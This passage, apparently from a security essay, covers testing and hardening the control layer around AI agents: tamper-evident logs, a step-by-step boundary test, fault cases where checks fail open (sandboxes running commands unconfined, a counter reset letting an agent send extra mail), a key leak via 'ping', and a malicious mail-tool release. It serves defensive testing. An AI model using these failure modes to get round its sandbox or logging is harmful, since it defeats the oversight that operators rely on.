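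Kodathala's design lets the gateway delete a person's data without invalidating the chain that reveals deletions. It encrypts the private contents and leaves the encrypted text out of the chained hash, which covers only a fingerprint of the contents and the decision. To delete the data, the gateway clears the encrypted text, keeps the rest of the record, and adds an entry about the deletion. The fingerprint remains, so for short values the firm should also destroy the key of the keyed hash.

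Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically, from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that the article does not require the logs to be cryptographically protected. A firm could therefore comply with a log that its own administrators can rewrite.

### A test procedure

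Tests of the boundary should start from the inventory of protected resources and the paths to them. For the office assistant, a tester could proceed like this:

1. Restore a saved clean copy of the machine before every run. Reset the test mailbox and any other outside service too, because a snapshot of the machine does not cover them.
2. Start an observer outside the agent, such as a kernel monitor on the host together with the mail server's log. A monitor attached only to the agent's process misses containers, because Docker starts them from its own background program. Pirch and colleagues had to follow Docker's commands as well.
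3. Switch off the checks, perform a forbidden action by hand, and confirm that the observer reports it. Otherwise a silent observer might simply be broken.
4. Switch the checks back on and try every path to each resource. For the payroll folder, that includes the file tool, a shell command, a link placed in the budget folder, a mail attachment and a scheduled job.
5. Run ordinary tasks, since a layer that refuses everything would pass the previous step.
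6. Compare the layer's log with the observer's.

The tester should then repeat the important attempts while something is failing or restarting:

| Fault | Safe outcome | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The policy check crashes | Tools refuse every request | In one set-up by Zhang and colleagues, tools on an approved list may still run |
| The sandbox cannot start | No commands run | Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs them unconfined |
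| The log stops accepting entries | The layer refuses risky requests | The agent continues without a record |
| The layer restarts after sending the one permitted message | The permission stays used up | A counter kept only in memory returns to zero |
| The agent starts in an untrusted folder | Nothing from the folder runs before the user consents | Early versions of Claude Code ran an attacker's command first |

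### What three trials can detect

Models do not always respond to an attack in the same way, so testers repeat each attempt. If an attack works with probability *p*, the chance that it succeeds at least once in three independent trials is 1 − (1 − *p*)³.

| Chance that the attack works each time | Chance of seeing it in three trials | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 5 |
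| 20% | 49% | 14 |
| 10% | 27% | 29 |
| 5% | 14% | 59 |
| 1% | 3% | 299 |

Three failed attempts are weak evidence of safety. At the 95% confidence level, they rule out only attacks that work more than about 63% of the time. The phishing prompt from Anthropic's exercise would almost certainly succeed at least once in three trials. An attack that works once in 20 attempts would probably fail all three, but a real attacker can try it hundreds of times.

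A tester can avoid much of this repetition by having a script issue the tool calls, as Li and colleagues did. If the checks follow fixed rules, one attempt per path and setting is usually enough. Checks that use a model as judge still need many trials, as do faults that depend on timing, such as those that occur when two requests arrive together.

### How a small core grows

Published counts of NanoClaw's code rose from about 500 core lines in early 2026 to about 29,300 runtime lines, but the two counts may not cover the same code. For a closer comparison, the software company VirtusLab put the whole codebase at about 35,000 tokens (the units in which models read text) in an early 2026 review. Assuming ten tokens per line, that is about 3,500 lines, so the like-for-like growth may be about eightfold.

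In its review, VirtusLab expected the code to stay minimal because NanoClaw discourages contributors from adding features to the core. But VirtusLab also asked for network controls, a log of every action and a choice of models. NanoClaw now offers network restrictions and several model providers, along with a credential vault and human approvals. Such requests probably explain some of the growth. Several of them improve security, so a core can grow a lot even when each decision is reasonable.

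NanoClaw's users add messaging channels through skills, which are instructions that a coding agent follows to modify the user's copy. This keeps the published core smaller, but when the agent edits the host program, it changes trusted code, and the people who reviewed the published version have not read the result.

NanoClaw's isolation has also changed, which a count of its lines of code would not show. VirtusLab reported that on macOS each agent ran in a container with its own kernel. NanoClaw now supports only Docker, whose containers share a kernel.

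### Rules for code, authority and updates

A few rules can slow this growth:

- Admit code to the core only if the layer could not enforce a rule with that code outside. The check on mail recipients qualifies, but a parser for calendar files does not.
- Review new authority as strictly as new code. Moving Cowork's file tool out of the virtual machine, for example, called for a review even if its code stayed the same.
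- When code leaves the core, take away its credentials and permissions as well.
- Set a size limit based on what a reviewer can read carefully. At 200 lines an hour, two eight-hour days allow 3,200 lines. Anyone who wants to exceed the limit should first look for something to remove.
- Have a person read every change to the core, including changes by a coding agent, and rerun the boundary tests.

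An automatic updater belongs in the trusted computing base (TCB) because whoever controls it can replace everything else. The firm should fix the exact version of each dependency and decide when to change it. This works for locally installed tools, but a remote tool can change at any time after approval, so Anthropic recommends first trying tools from outside its reviewed directory on fake data.

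A clean history is not enough reason to trust the next release. According to Kodathala, the developers of postmark-mcp, a mail tool for agents, published 15 clean releases before one that stole email. Tests on fake data would have passed until then. If the office assistant's mail tool began copying messages to an outsider, comparing the layer's log with the mail server's could reveal the extra recipients, but only after the first messages had been sent. Waiting briefly before installing a new release, as PyPI recommends, would give other people time to find such code.

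### When AI finds the flaws

If AI makes flaws much easier to find, as Dai Zovi argues, unnecessary attack surface becomes riskier to keep. Unmitigated Risk adds that firms used to put off removing excess code and privileges for years because attackers were unlikely to find any particular flaw soon. A five-year cleanup plan no longer makes sense if attackers may find the flaws in six months.

The main reply is that defenders have the same tools. Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, partly because of the damage it could do, but expected to release similarly capable models more widely as defenders hardened critical systems. Claude's repairs and proofs for open-source libraries are an example of this hardening.

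Equal tools do not quite cancel out, because users take time to install repairs. Suppose attackers and developers each find a given flaw at the same average rate *a*, and users install the repair after a delay *L*. Attackers find the flaw first half the time. In the other half, they may still find it during the delay:

chance that attackers find the flaw before users install the repair = ½ + ½(1 − e^(−*aL*))

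With one discovery every ten years and a delay of a tenth of a year, the chance is 50.5%. It rises to 55% if both sides find flaws ten times faster, and to 82% if they find them a hundred times faster. These inputs are invented. Publishing a repair can also show attackers where to look, as may have happened with LiteLLM. Automatic installation would shorten the delay, but it would also spread a malicious release faster.

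Developers can search new code for flaws before releasing it, an advantage the formula leaves out. If they use tools as good as the attackers' and repair what they find, far fewer flaws remain for attackers to find. This favours small cores in the short run, because a thorough search or proof takes less work when there is less code. If searching becomes easy enough, a large core that developers have searched thoroughly could be safer than a small one that nobody has checked.

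Better bug-finding does much less to reduce excess authority. The `ping` command that leaked keys from Claude Code was working as designed, so its code needed no repair. A firm that scans the assistant's mail tool for flaws every night must still decide whether the tool needs the password to the whole mailbox.
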